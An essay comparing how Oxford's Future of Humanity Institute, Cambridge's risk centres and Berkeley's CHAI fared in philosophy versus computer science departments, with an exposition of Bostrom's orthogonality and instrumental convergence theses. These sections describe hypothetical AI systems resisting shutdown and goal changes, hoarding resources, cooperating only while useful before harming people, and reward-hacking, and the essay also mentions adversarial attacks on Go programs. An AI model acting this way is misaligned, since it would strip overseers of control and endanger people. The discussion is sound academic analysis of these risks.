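# Philosophy Departments and Computer Science Departments as Homes for AI Risk Research

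## Which centres are compared, and what does a host department control?

Researchers who work on the risks of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) study how very capable machines could cause large-scale harm, up to human extinction, and how people could prevent it. Universities began hosting this research in the 2000s. It had no discipline of its own, so each university had to choose where to put it. Oxford put it in its philosophy faculty, Cambridge set up centres under humanities leadership, and the University of California, Berkeley, chose computer science.

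Oxford's centre became known for books and concepts, and Berkeley's for mathematical models and experiments on learning systems, while the Cambridge centres worked on risk, policy and the ethics of AI. These differences may not be due to the host departments, because the centres also had different leaders, donors and university administrators, any of which could explain a good part of the variation.

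### The four centres

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher, founded the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford in 2005, initially for three years. The fullest account of the institute is *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* by Sandberg (2024), one of its researchers, who warns that his history is neither unbiased nor complete. FHI belonged to the Faculty of Philosophy, although its first funding came through an interdisciplinary body, now the Oxford Martin School. It grew from a director and three salaried researchers to about 40 staff, and closed in April 2024. Its ideas reached the public through two books, Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), on machines that far exceed human intelligence, and Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020), on the whole range of threats to humanity's future.

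Cambridge has two centres. The astronomer Martin Rees, the philosopher Huw Price and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, set up the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in 2012, though its first postdoctoral researchers started only in September 2015, according to its *About us* page. Rees's *On the Future* (2018) is the book most closely tied to CSER. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence (CFI) followed in October 2016. In *Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence*, written for a newsletter for philosophers of science, Price, its academic director, listed partners at Oxford, Imperial College London and Berkeley, and core funding of £10 million over ten years from the Leverhulme Trust.

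Stuart Russell, a computer scientist and co-author of the standard textbook on AI, founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at Berkeley in 2016. Open Philanthropy, the foundation that supported the launch, listed his seven co-investigators and collaborators by department. Six were computer scientists, at Berkeley, Cornell and Michigan, and the seventh was a psychologist. Russell explained the centre's programme to general readers in *Human Compatible* (2019).

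| Centre | Founded | Founders and their fields | Host | Associated book | Status in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FHI | 2005 | Nick Bostrom (philosophy) | Faculty of Philosophy, Oxford | *Superintelligence* (2014); *The Precipice* (2020) | Closed 16 April 2024 |
| CSER | 2012 | Martin Rees (astronomy), Huw Price (philosophy), Jaan Tallinn (software business) | School of Arts and Humanities, Cambridge, through an institute launched in 2023 | *On the Future* (2018) | Open |
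| CFI | 2016 | CSER, with Huw Price (philosophy) as academic director | The same institute and school as CSER | No single book | Open |
| CHAI | 2016 | Stuart Russell (computer science) | Computer Science Division, Berkeley | *Human Compatible* (2019) | Open |

The two Cambridge centres now sit inside the Institute for Technology and Humanity, together with a third, the Centre for Human-Inspired AI. The institute's *People* page lists Sonja Amadae, a professor of international and global history, as director of CSER, and Stephen Cave as academic director and Rachel Adams as executive director of CFI. If CFI's ten-year grant began when the centre launched, it would run out this month. CHAI is also active, and invited about 250 people to its tenth annual workshop, scheduled for June (Center for Human-Compatible AI, 2026).

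### Four terms

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of humanity's long-term potential. An unshakeable tyranny could therefore count as an existential catastrophe even if humanity survived. CSER's stated aim is slightly different. It seeks to reduce the risk of extinction or "civilizational collapse", and a civilisation might collapse and recover.

Alignment is the problem of making an AI system pursue what its designers or users intend. Price wrote of aligning AI "reliably with human values", which is a stricter goal because a system could do exactly what its user intends and still harm everyone else. Existential risk covers asteroids and engineered viruses as well as AI, so a centre can study it without working on alignment. Much alignment research concerns ordinary failures that don't threaten anyone's survival.

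Machine learning is the branch of AI in which a program acquires its behaviour from data or from trial and error, rather than from rules that a programmer wrote by hand, as in older methods. Nearly all of today's leading AI systems are built this way. Technical faculty are professors in computer science, engineering or statistics who supervise doctoral students and publish where AI researchers publish. Russell meets this definition, but Bostrom does not. A centre may employ capable programmers and mathematicians and still have no technical faculty, if none of them holds a post that allows them to supervise doctoral students.

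### What the host controls

A host department is the faculty or department that employs a centre's staff and approves its hires, grants and students. At Oxford, Sandberg recalls, senior appointments of people whose home discipline lay outside philosophy were "nearly impossible to arrange". At Berkeley, by contrast, a research fellow at the Center for Human-Compatible AI must have, or be about to obtain, a doctorate in computer science, statistics, mathematics or theoretical economics, according to the centre's *Work With Us* page, but need not have worked on the control of AI before. Bostrom, whose doctorate is in philosophy, would not have qualified. Neither restriction was absolute. FHI hired Stuart Armstrong and Daniel Dewey as technical AI safety researchers in 2011 and 2012, and the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Our People* page lists a political scientist among the fellows. At Oxford,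 at least, the difficulty was greatest for senior posts, which let a group supervise students and represent itself within a discipline.

The host also influences what counts as good work. In FHI's early years, some appointment panels included faculty from outside the institute, and candidates had to show output that those faculty could understand. Members felt strong pressure to write papers that other academics would recognise as academic, sometimes on topics they thought less relevant. Sandberg blames much of this on a shortage of money, so it can't be explained by philosophers' taste alone. At Berkeley, working code counts as an achievement. The University of California, Berkeley's job advertisement *Assistant Research Scientist AI Safety Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists as preferred qualifications a strong record at leading conferences and journals, fluency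 in Python or C++, and experience building open-source research software or AI benchmarks (standard tests on which researchers compare systems). It also favours fluency in a non-technical subject, such as philosophy.

The centres may differ most in doctoral training. Applicants who want to study with CHAI's professors apply to a Berkeley graduate programme and, if admitted, can write a thesis on alignment under a CHAI supervisor. In *Progress Report*, the centre's director, Russell (2023), counted 32 papers by student researchers and four completed doctorates between May 2022 and April 2023. Two of the four graduates went to other academic posts, one to the AI company DeepMind and one to a new AI safety organisation, FAR.ai. FHI came to doctoral training late, in 2018, with a scholarship scheme for students already at Oxford. Its scholars' subjects included law, engineering, computer science,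 clinical medicine and zoology. FHI could give these students money and a community, but a computer scientist among them still answered to the computer science department for the degree. Cambridge is a mixed case. Mapping the Arts and Humanities' *Institute for Technology and Humanity, University of Cambridge* lists several master's degrees, including ones in global risk and the ethics of AI, and a doctoral programme in human-inspired AI.

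The host also controls money, since donors give it to the university and university staff must release it before a centre can spend it. Sandberg gives the example of a small grant that both the funder and the University of Oxford had already approved. Getting it into FHI's account within the Philosophy Faculty took 308 emails, though a badly run department in any discipline could have required as many. At Cambridge, control runs through humanities administrators, and the university advertised for a manager of the Institute for Technology and Humanity who would report to the Deputy Secretary of the School of Arts and Humanities. Some centres work around their host. CHAI's staff page, for example, describes Russell's executive assistant as an employee of the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a separate organisation.

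A host department also determines whom researchers meet day to day. For its first years FHI shared offices in Littlegate House with the Oxford Uehiro Centre for Practical Ethics, and the two stayed close until FHI moved in 2021. CHAI works within Berkeley AI Research, the university's AI laboratory, and anybody at Berkeley may attend its weekly seminar. FHI met machine learning researchers largely by inviting them. Demis Hassabis, who had just founded DeepMind, spoke at its conference in January 2011, and Russell gave the keynote at another in 2013. At Berkeley, machine learning researchers worked nearby and could criticise an idea while it was still half-formed.

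### Two ways of publishing

Philosophers build their reputations on journal articles and books. These typically have one author, and a journal may take many months to review an article. The result is the argument itself, which readers test by looking for a false premise or a bad inference. Publication can take years. *Superintelligence*, for example, grew out of a book on existential risk that Bostrom began in 2009, in which the chapter on AI outgrew the rest. He showed an early manuscript to conference guests in January 2011 and published the book in 2014.

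Machine learning researchers publish mainly at conferences, the best known of which are NeurIPS (the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems) and ICML (the International Conference on Machine Learning). Authors submit complete papers by a yearly deadline, referees judge them within a few months, and a paper in the proceedings counts about as much as a journal article does in other fields. Russell's report lists his ICML papers under the heading "Journal Articles". One of them, *Adversarial policies beat superhuman Go AIs*, has eleven authors and describes a simple strategy that defeats programs that play the board game Go better than any person, though no human player would fall for it. A preprint was online by February 2023, and the paper appeared in that year's ICML proceedings. Readers who doubt the result can replay the games instead of weighing premises.

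Joint authorship depends partly on how easily the work can be divided. An experiment needs people to write code, run it and analyse the results, and doctoral students do much of this alongside their supervisors. A philosophical argument is harder to divide among several people.

The two traditions do not differ in the quantity of work they publish. FHI was tiny, but between November 2005 and July 2007 it produced 40 journal papers, 43 other articles and book chapters, and five books, though Sandberg concedes that a fair amount of this may have served the terms of grants more than the institute's purposes. FHI also departed from the philosophical pattern. Bostrom published with the physicist Max Tegmark in *Nature* in 2005, and FHI researchers later published at AI conferences, partly because AI practitioners doubted that the subject had any real science in it.

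These norms affect hiring. A computer science panel has little practice judging monographs, and a philosophy panel may not know how to assess the contribution of someone listed seventh on an eleven-author conference paper. A young researcher who publishes well by one department's standards may therefore look weak to the other, whatever the quality of the work.

### The trouble with comparing three universities

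Four centres are a very small sample, and the two at Cambridge are almost a single case because they share a university, a founder and now an institute. The Oxford and Berkeley centres differ in almost every way, including their country (Britain and the United States) and their founding dates, which are eleven years apart.

Russell could start in 2016 with an audience that Bostrom had lacked in 2005, and he would have had it in any department. Sandberg points out that academic funders in 2005 wanted research with prestige, a track record and a clear disciplinary home, and FHI had none of these. By 2016 *Superintelligence* had been a bestseller for two years, and a 2015 conference in Puerto Rico, which CSER helped to organise, had led to an open letter in which thousands of researchers backed work on safe and beneficial AI.

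Open Philanthropy wrote that Stuart Russell seemed more focused on risks from AI than "any comparably senior, mainstream academic of whom we are aware". If the foundation was right, we cannot safely infer from CHAI what a computer science department would do without him.

The centres' donors overlapped. Open Philanthropy became FHI's most important funder and also supported CHAI. The Leverhulme Trust funded CFI and gave Russell about $1.5 million over ten years. This overlap helps the comparison because it makes it harder to explain every contrast by donors' wishes, but it also means that the cases are not independent. People moved between the centres too. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, FHI's administrator, became the founding executive director of CSER, and Michael Cohen took his doctorate at Oxford before joining CHAI as a postdoctoral fellow. An idea in a Berkeley paper may therefore have originated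 at Oxford.

The better evidence probably comes from changes within a single centre, where some of these factors stayed fixed. FHI's income rose sharply after 2014 while it remained in the same faculty, so one can ask which of its problems the extra money solved. Its governance group left the university in 2021 and continued as an independent organisation, which is closer to a test of the host itself. There are few such cases, and the main source for both of these is a former member of the institute.

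## What did the Oxford institute produce in a philosophy faculty?

FHI was part of the philosophy faculty because its founder, Nick Bostrom, already worked there. He had studied philosophy, mathematics, logic and artificial intelligence at Gothenburg, then taken postgraduate degrees in philosophy, physics and computational neuroscience. By 2003 he was a postdoctoral fellow in Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy, according to the journalist Tom Ough's history of the institute in *The Anti-Catastrophe League* (2025). A computer scientist with the same interests and donor might well have put the institute somewhere else.

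The donor was James Martin, who had made his money in information technology and later produced a documentary in which Bostrom appeared. Julian Savulescu, another young philosopher, told Bostrom that Martin planned to fund research on the future at Oxford, and Bostrom made his case to the university's development office. According to institute folklore, the university also seated Bostrom and Martin together at a dinner, though Bostrom can no longer say which dinner happened when. In 2005 Martin gave Oxford more than £70 million, then the largest gift in its history. FHI received a small share, which Sandberg puts at £1.3 million between 2006 and 2012.

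### From human enhancement to AI

The institute's first major project was on human enhancement, not AI. ENHANCE, which ran from 2006 to 2008, was an EU-funded study of the ethics and social effects of using technology to improve human abilities. FHI and the Uehiro Centre took the part on cognitive enhancement. This was recognisable applied ethics, and some of FHI's work on enhancement appeared in good philosophy journals, such as the test for status quo bias that Bostrom and Toby Ord published in *Ethics* in 2006. The team produced the "deliverables" that the grant required, and the grant also let them work on the questions they cared about more.

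The enhancement papers were more than a pretext. Bostrom and Anders Sandberg had both belonged to an online community of transhumanists, people who want to improve human biology radically, so the grant paid for work on something they already believed in. The appointment panels were also somewhat flexible. Sandberg, who had a doctorate in computational neuroscience, explained some neuroscience to the faculty members who interviewed him in 2005, and they hired him.

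By about 2010 the institute was winding down its work on enhancement. The academic debate had settled into fixed positions, and enhancement looked likely to matter less in the coming years than catastrophic risks or AI. Funders continued to influence the choice of topics. Between 2013 and 2016 the reinsurance company Amlin paid FHI £0.9 million to study whether insurers that rely on the same imperfect catastrophe models could fail together. Sandberg thinks this was the Oxford philosophy department's first industry collaboration, and admits that it was not a natural fit.

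AI was one of several dangers discussed at FHI's 2008 conference on global catastrophic risks. It became central after 2009, as the AI chapter of Bostrom's planned book on existential risk outgrew the rest. The main problem, machines that could improve their own design, turned out to be much deeper than he had expected. A study group at FHI discussed his drafts, and its members also wrote their own papers. Bostrom published the core of his argument in 2012 as an article in the journal *Minds and Machines*, and *Superintelligence* followed in 2014.

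This is a slow way to work, and FHI's staff could do it because they had no teaching duties. Elon Musk and Bill Gates praised *Superintelligence* in public, and in October 2015 Bostrom briefed a United Nations committee on the dangers of future technologies.

### The orthogonality thesis

The 2012 article sets out two theses on which much of the book depends. Both concern an agent's final goals, which it pursues for their own sake, as opposed to its instrumental goals, which it pursues as a means to something else.

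The orthogonality thesis, as Bostrom (2012) states it in *The Superintelligent Will*, holds that an agent with almost any level of intelligence could in principle have almost any final goal. By intelligence he means "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning". The argument is that a system that searches for good plans needs some measure of which outcomes are good, but the search can use any measure. An extremely intelligent machine could therefore spend its existence counting the grains of sand on the Philippine island of Boracay or calculating the decimals of pi.

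Bostrom gives several reasons why a highly intelligent machine might keep counting sand, although many people's first reaction is that it would see that the task was pointless or wrong and stop. David Hume held that beliefs cannot motivate action without a desire. If he was right, a machine could learn every moral truth and carry on counting. Even if Hume was wrong and some beliefs do motivate, a machine might have stronger desires that override them, or it might become very intelligent without acquiring those beliefs. Its workings might even be so alien that nothing in them corresponds to a belief or a desire.

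Bostrom also borrows a case from the Oxford philosopher Derek Parfit, in whose house he and Sandberg were lodging in 2006. Parfit imagined a man who cares about his future pains in the normal way, except that he is indifferent to any that will fall on a Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a slight ache on Wednesday. Parfit thought this irrational. Bostrom takes no side, but points out that the man could still be excellent at planning.

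The defence works partly by narrowing the meaning of "intelligence". Anyone who thinks that intelligence includes moral understanding will feel that Bostrom has changed the subject. I think he can accept that objection, because a machine that plans very well and understands nothing about morality is dangerous whatever we call it. The mathematician Olle Häggström later looked for weaknesses in both theses from four directions, including moral realism, the view that there are objective moral facts (*Challenges to the Omohundro–Bostrom framework for AI motivations*, 2018).

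The larger difficulty is that the thesis claims so little. It concerns which agents are possible, and Bostrom allows exceptions even there. A very simple system could not hold very complicated goals, and an agent that badly wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. We cannot infer from the thesis which goals engineers will actually give their machines. Bostrom needs a further claim to address that question, namely that it would probably be easier to build a superintelligence that cares only about pi than one that cares about human welfare.

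Ben Garfinkel, a research fellow at FHI, challenged the assumptions behind this further claim in an interview for the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours (Lempel, Wiblin and Harris (2020), in *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments*). He had studied physics, mathematics and philosophy at Yale, and *Superintelligence* had drawn him into the field. Garfinkel accepts the orthogonality thesis but rejects a picture that often comes with it, in which making a machine intelligent and choosing its goals are separate tasks, so engineers must work out how to choose its goals before they finish making it intelligent.

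His example is a house-cleaning robot whose designers use reinforcement learning, a method in which a program tries out actions and gradually comes to favour those that earn a numerical reward. They reward the robot for reducing dust. In simulation, it throws out dusty valuables and rips open the sofa to get at the dust inside. The designers add conditions, but no simple line of code captures the difference between rubbish and a keepsake. Nobody would buy the robot until they found a better way to convey what they want, perhaps by letting it learn from people's reactions. On this view, the arrival of capable machines depends on progress in alignment research, so there is less of a race between the two.

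Garfinkel acknowledges that this objection could fail. If an AI system planned cities, its plans might look sensible for years before anyone noticed the damage. Its designers might have solved enough of the alignment problem to make it useful but not safe. A reckless person might also keep developing a system that everyone else would abandon. These are large concessions, because *Superintelligence* is mostly about failures that people do not spot in time. The objection is most convincing for machines whose mistakes are obvious.

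### The instrumental convergence thesis

Bostrom's second thesis is that agents with very different final goals will tend to pursue some of the same means. He lists five: staying in existence, keeping their final goals unchanged, becoming more intelligent, improving their technology and acquiring resources. He credits the underlying idea to two 2008 papers by Stephen Omohundro, who called such tendencies "basic drives".

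The machine that calculates pi will produce more decimals if it is still running tomorrow, so it has a reason to keep running even if it places no value on its own survival. It would produce fewer if somebody gave it a new goal, so it also has a reason to prevent that. Faster algorithms, better hardware and more energy would also help it produce more. Even a machine with a modest goal might use more and more resources. A machine told to make 32 paperclips could make them, check the count, and then build more equipment to check it again. Each check would add less certainty than the one before, but the machine would have no reason to stop if using resources had no downside for it and it had no better use for them.

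Together the theses suggest that a machine's record of cooperation is weak evidence that it is safe. While people are useful to the pi machine, helping them may be its best way to get more decimals. If it later finds that it could get more by destroying them, it will do so without any change in its goals.

Bostrom qualifies this claim more than his popular reputation suggests. An agent with reliable advisers may have little use for extra intelligence of its own, and one among rivals of similar power may lose more than it gains by expanding. His most dramatic case, in which a machine colonises space for raw materials, assumes the machine is a "singleton", an agent with no serious opposition.

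Garfinkel objects to predicting what technology people will build from what most possible designs would do. The argument he often meets is that most goals lead a capable agent to do terrible things, so we will probably build an agent that does them. But most combinations of open and closed windows on an aeroplane have at least one window open, and nobody expects aeroplanes to fly like that, because engineers choose among possible designs with great care. He adds that machine learning researchers adjust a system in small steps and look at the results, so they should notice if it is starting to behave terribly.

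This doesn't refute Bostrom's thesis, since a wide range of agents might still have reasons to gather resources. But it weakens the inference from that thesis to a forecast, which now depends on how reliably training produces the goals that engineers intend. Garfinkel mentioned one reason to doubt that reliability, though he said he didn't yet properly understand it. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit organisation, had suggested that a system might acquire its own goal during training, behave as its designers hoped, and then competently pursue something else once its surroundings changed. If they are right, watching each small step is less of a safeguard than he supposed.

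### One agent or many services?

Garfinkel also complained that the classic arguments assume a particular history, in which AI does only narrow things for years and changes the world little. Then, within perhaps a day or a month, somebody has a machine that can do roughly what a human brain can, and soon afterwards a far more intelligent one. He calls this the "brain in a box" scenario, a phrase he takes from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. As far as he remembered, *Superintelligence* never directly argues that this is more likely than a gradual widening of what machines can do. He expected the gradual version, in which people would see small failures before large ones.

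His colleague Eric Drexler had gone further and questioned the need for a single agent. Drexler, an engineer best known for his early work on nanotechnology, joined FHI in 2011. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) complained that studies of superintelligence usually imagine a mind that pursues a goal rationally, an abstraction that scholars first developed as an idealised model of human decision makers. He preferred to begin with the research and development that produces AI systems and the tasks they perform, which he called services.

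Research and development consists of tasks, so AI can gradually take over more of it, and each improvement helps produce the next. In a talk in Puerto Rico that January, *The Comprehensive AI Services framework*, Drexler (2019) followed this process to the point where AI services cover every task people want done, including developing new services. Society would then have the benefits that others expect from a single superintelligent agent, without needing to build one. Customers could still order agents, but progress would not depend on them. The EA Forum's reference page *Comprehensive AI Services* quotes his description of agents as "a class of service-providing products".

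Garfinkel summarised the case for expecting specialised systems. At the time, it was easier to build a separate program for each of two tasks than one that did both well, as with programs for playing Atari games. Larger organisms have more specialised cells, and richer economies have more specialised workers. Concern about the dangers of very general agents would be another reason to choose narrow ones.

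There are good reasons for doubt. The blog post *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), written after several months of conversations with Drexler, called his ideas important but was sceptical about many of his conclusions. People may want a general agent precisely because they can leave it alone to make money for them. Sandberg says the report "prefigured many of the later developments", though he is judging a colleague's work. Later language models are mixed evidence for Drexler's ideas. Companies sell them as services, but each model handles an enormous variety of tasks, and developers increasingly build agents out of them.

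### Technical researchers on a philosophy payroll

*Superintelligence* contains little about machine learning. Garfinkel recalled that its chapter on giving machines goals has about two paragraphs on reinforcement learning. Bostrom began the book in 2009, before the main successes of modern machine learning, and he wanted conclusions that would hold for any kind of AI, so the philosophy faculty may not be the reason for the gap.

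FHI had already hired Armstrong and Dewey for technical work while Bostrom was still writing. In 2012 Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom published a paper on confining an AI that only answers questions, so that it has few ways to affect the world. FHI researchers also studied how to make a machine indifferent to certain facts and how people could safely interrupt one.

Jan Leike is the most prominent technical researcher to have worked at FHI, which employed him early in his career. After he left, he helped create reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers, a second program learns to predict their preferences, and developers use its predictions to train the model. Ough writes in *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute* that every major language model now relies on this method. Because Leike did this work after leaving FHI, it is weak evidence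 of what a philosophy faculty can produce. He later led alignment research at OpenAI before moving to Anthropic.

Owain Evans stayed longer and is a better test case. He was taking part in FHI seminars by May 2012, and Bostrom thanks him in the article on the two theses. Some of his research concerned inverse reinforcement learning, inferring what an agent wants from how it behaves. This is hard because people often act against their own wishes. If a program took every action as a sign of what a person wanted, it would conclude that a smoker trying to quit wanted to smoke. In 2017 Evans and three co-authors published an online book, *Modeling Agents with Probabilistic Programs*. That year he also worked on reinforcement learning in which a human overseer can step in while the machine is still learning.

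### TruthfulQA

Evans's best-known work from this period is a benchmark for language models, programs that generate text by predicting which words come next. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) measures how often these models state falsehoods. It focuses especially on "imitative falsehoods", errors that a model makes because it learned to imitate text from the web, including the mistakes in it. A model that imitates better may repeat those mistakes more faithfully.

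The benchmark has 817 questions in 38 categories, including health, law, finance and politics. One asks what happens if you crack your knuckles a lot. The three researchers first wrote questions that some people would get wrong, tried them on the largest version of OpenAI's GPT-3, and dropped those it consistently answered correctly, which left 437. They then used what they had learned to write another 380 without first testing them on the model.

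An answer counted as truthful if it asserted nothing false. A model could therefore get a perfect score for truthfulness by replying "No comment" every time, so the researchers also recorded whether each answer was informative. They judged all the answers themselves. The best model, GPT-3 with an instruction that encouraged it to be helpful, gave truthful answers to 58% of the questions, compared with 94% for a human. Its answers were both truthful and informative for 21% of the questions, compared with 87% for the human.

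More surprisingly, the largest models were generally the least truthful, although larger models did better on most tests of language. In one family, the largest model was 17% less truthful than one a sixtieth of its size. Asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 replied only that you smash a mirror, which is true but uninformative, while the largest predicted seven years of bad luck. To check whether the odd wording of the questions had tripped up the larger models, the researchers tried questions with the same form that did not touch on any misconception. The larger models did better than the smaller ones on these, which supports the explanation that the false answers came from imitation.

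The human score deserves some caution because it comes from one person, who answered 250 of the questions with internet access. A second outsider, who checked a sample of 100, disagreed with the reference answers on 7%. These weaknesses are too small to close the gap of 36 percentage points. The finding about size applies more narrowly, to models that had mostly learned to imitate text. Lin and colleagues suggested that other kinds of training would improve truthfulness more than greater size would. Newer models that outside groups tested for them did improve, but still scored well below the human.

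Lin and colleagues published the paper in 2022 at the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics, a leading conference on language technology. Writing after FHI closed in 2024, Ough says that major developers still used the benchmark. Its continued use is evidence of influence, but much weaker evidence that it can still distinguish more truthful models from less truthful ones. The questions and answers have been public since 2021, so newer models may have been trained on them, and a high score could reflect memorization. The original percentages describe GPT-3 and its contemporaries, not models in 2026.

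### Governance and surveys

From 2017 FHI also produced a good deal of social science. Allan Dafoe, a political scientist, joined that year to set up a programme on the governance of AI, meaning the rules and institutions that might steer its development. The reasoning was that a technical solution to alignment would achieve little if companies or governments did not use it. Armstrong, Bostrom and Carl Shulman had already modelled part of this problem in a paper showing that competitors in a winner-takes-all race to build AI have reason to cut corners on safety.

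Dafoe published a research agenda in 2018, and the programme became FHI's largest team before leaving the university. Its members wrote for officials and companies as well as scholars. Jeffrey Ding's 2018 report on China's AI capabilities challenged common beliefs about the country's competition with the United States. A workshop in 2017 led to a much-cited report on how criminals and hostile states might misuse AI. Other researchers proposed a "windfall clause" to spread the gains from advanced AI beyond the companies that built it. Some looked for lessons in the failed attempt to put nuclear weapons under international control after the Second World War.

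The institute's surveys of experts began with a small one that Sandberg and Bostrom reported in 2011. Vincent Müller and Bostrom carried out another, and Katja Grace led a larger one in 2017 with Evans and Dafoe among her co-authors. All three asked specialists when they expected machines to match human abilities. Sandberg acknowledges that experts disagree widely and may forecast badly, but he thinks it is worth knowing what people in the field believe.

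### How much of it was philosophy?

According to Ough, FHI came to employ many more non-philosophers than philosophers. Its output is hard to sort by discipline because so many of the staff had a background in more than one. Ord, whose book *The Precipice* is moral philosophy for general readers, began as a computer scientist. Bostrom had trained in physics and neuroscience.

With that caution, philosophers can take credit for most of the enhancement ethics and the existential risk literature, and for some of the later work on whether AI systems could be conscious. The two theses are philosophical in a more limited sense. Omohundro had already published the idea behind instrumental convergence, and people outside universities had argued about such things for years. Bostrom defined the claims, separated them from stronger ones and answered the obvious objections, as philosophers are trained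 to do. This gave later critics precise claims to dispute. Garfinkel, for example, accepted one thesis but rejected the claim usually paired with it, which would have been hard to do if nobody had distinguished the two.

Drexler's report came from an engineer and the governance programme from a political scientist. Neither depended much on being in a philosophy faculty, and nor did most of the technical papers. FHI's staff and funding changed between *Superintelligence* and TruthfulQA, as did the state of AI, but its host department stayed the same. The department alone therefore cannot explain the abstract style of the early work.

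TruthfulQA also shows what kind of machine learning research an institute like this could do. Jacob Hilton, one of its three authors, worked at OpenAI, and the team tested models that other organisations had trained. Most of the work was writing questions, deciding what should count as a true answer and judging the replies. A group could do this without its own computing laboratory, and some of the work would be familiar to a philosopher.

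## How did the philosophy faculty constrain the Oxford institute?

The philosophy faculty let FHI's researchers choose their own subjects and did not make them teach. The two sides disagreed mostly over appointments, money and paperwork. Nearly all the published evidence about these disputes comes from FHI, and the faculty may have good answers to many of the complaints that it has not published. When Ough asked to interview Chris Timpson, who according to FHI staff became faculty chair in 2018, Timpson declined to comment. The university answered Ough's detailed questions by repeating its statement on the closure, in which it recognised FHI's contribution to an emerging field and said it had decided to close the institute after considering "the best structures for conducting our academic research".

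### Appointments

FHI did get some senior people from other disciplines, including Drexler and Dafoe, so the barrier Sandberg describes was not complete. He also says FHI could not hire anyone without a conventional academic background, by which he means a postdoctoral post at an elite university. In his view, this worked against minorities and in some cases practically prevented FHI from hiring people from under-represented groups.

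The rule was awkward for a field that had developed partly outside universities. Bostrom could publish with Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had left school in his teens, but the faculty would very likely not have approved Yudkowsky's appointment.

Bostrom blamed the faculty's habits. He told Ough that it would hire someone to teach ancient philosophy and, when that person retired 40 years later, hire someone else to teach it. But the faculty was clearly willing to enter new fields. It had recently made five permanent appointments in feminist philosophy and planned others in Indian and medieval Islamic philosophy, according to the University of Oxford's *Unit-level environment template (REF5b)*, which the faculty wrote for the 2021 Research Excellence Framework, a national exercise that grades university research.

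The faculty hired slowly and chose the fields in advance. It reviewed its priorities at meetings each year, a strategy group refined them, and the Faculty Board decided. The faculty aimed to cover all the major areas of philosophy, whereas Bostrom wanted to find an exceptional generalist, hire that person quickly and settle the topic later. A former member of his team said that FHI once lost a recruit because the faculty took too long.

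FHI may have caused some of its own trouble in attracting senior people. It offered contracts of two or three years because, as Sandberg explains, dismissing anyone at Oxford was practically impossible. It offered perhaps 30% of its hires the chance to stay on. These terms let FHI take chances on untested people, but a professor with a permanent job elsewhere would have had little reason to accept them.

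### What counted as good work

Niel Bowerman, FHI's assistant director from 2015 to 2017, told Ough that the faculty's "currency" was highly cited papers in prestigious journals, while FHI's was "cool ideas that could improve the world". An academic from another department had the impression that the philosophers had little regard for the institute.

While FHI was short of money, it had to produce some work that the faculty valued. After *Superintelligence* was published, it attracted donors who attached fewer conditions. Ough thinks this widened the mismatch between FHI and the faculty. That seems plausible, because the money freed FHI from writing papers it thought unimportant, which were the ones the faculty could most easily appreciate.

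Bowerman slightly overstates the contrast, however. The national assessment also rewards research that has an effect outside universities, so the faculty had reason to value FHI's work with governments. In the University of Oxford's 2021 statement, the faculty credited FHI with a history of "significant public engagement and impact". But the faculty wrote the statement to earn a good grade, so it is weak evidence of what its members thought in private.

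### Money that FHI could not spend

In 2018 Open Philanthropy gave FHI £13.3 million, then the largest donation in the faculty's history. Much of it went unspent. Sandberg says this was because the faculty had few administrators to process new appointments and, by 2020, had stopped FHI from hiring altogether.

Jan Kulveit, an FHI researcher, had led a project that forecast the first wave of COVID-19, and he wanted to extend it to medium-range forecasts for the whole world. A philanthropic funder offered to pay. Ough (2025) reports in *The Misfit Prodigy*, his book's chapter on FHI, that the university found the grant too difficult to accept, partly because the money would have gone to software engineers outside Oxford. The expansion never happened. Kulveit blamed a mismatch between the speed of the crisis and the speed at which universities process grants. A computer science department at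 Oxford might have been just as slow.

Some of the restrictions were petty. After FHI moved in 2021 to Trajan House, an office building it shared with several charities, university rules barred its staff from using the nap room. FHI also had to follow the university's pay scales for everyone, so even though it had rich donors, it could offer only a very low salary to a Yale law graduate who joined its administration.

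In a 2018 poem, which Sandberg reprints, Bostrom complained of a thousand meetings and a thousand emails, but he also wrote that Oxford's inefficiency left "spaces and hiding places" where something odd could grow. A more efficient university might have questioned FHI's purpose sooner.

### From the freeze to the closure

In late 2020 FHI lost the right to hire staff or raise money, though it sometimes negotiated exceptions. Sandberg says the faculty imposed the freeze, while Ough says the university did, and neither gives an official reason. Every former member Ough interviewed believed the freeze and other measures were meant to throttle the institute.

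The governance programme left in 2021 and became the independent Centre for the Governance of AI. Sandberg says it left to escape the faculty administration's restrictions and has had great success since. The team gave up the Oxford name to be rid of those restrictions, which is good evidence that they mattered. Its later success is weaker evidence, because interest in AI policy grew enormously after 2021 and a capable team might have flourished anywhere that let it hire.

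FHI also asked Open Philanthropy to press its case for more autonomy with the vice-chancellor, the head of the university. By FHI's account, the approach was poorly received. In August 2021 Owen Cotton-Barratt, the mathematician who ran FHI's two-year programme for young researchers, resigned. By June 2022, when the senior administrator Tanya Singh left, FHI had shrunk to its 2017 size. The faculty lent FHI a part-time administrator who covered a fraction of Singh's hours.

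Senior staff looked for ways to escape the faculty's constraints. They considered joining one of Oxford's colleges, transferring to the Faculty of Physics, leaving the university, or appointing a chief executive to manage the institute while Bostrom remained in charge of research. None of these plans succeeded. Some staff suspected the philosophers of sabotaging the transfer to Physics, but Ough reports no evidence of this.

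FHI's staff seem to have chosen physics to get different administrators. They can hardly have been looking for a better intellectual home, since most of their work on AI was no closer to physics than to philosophy. They were also reluctant to give up their association with Oxford, which left them fewer options than the governance team had.

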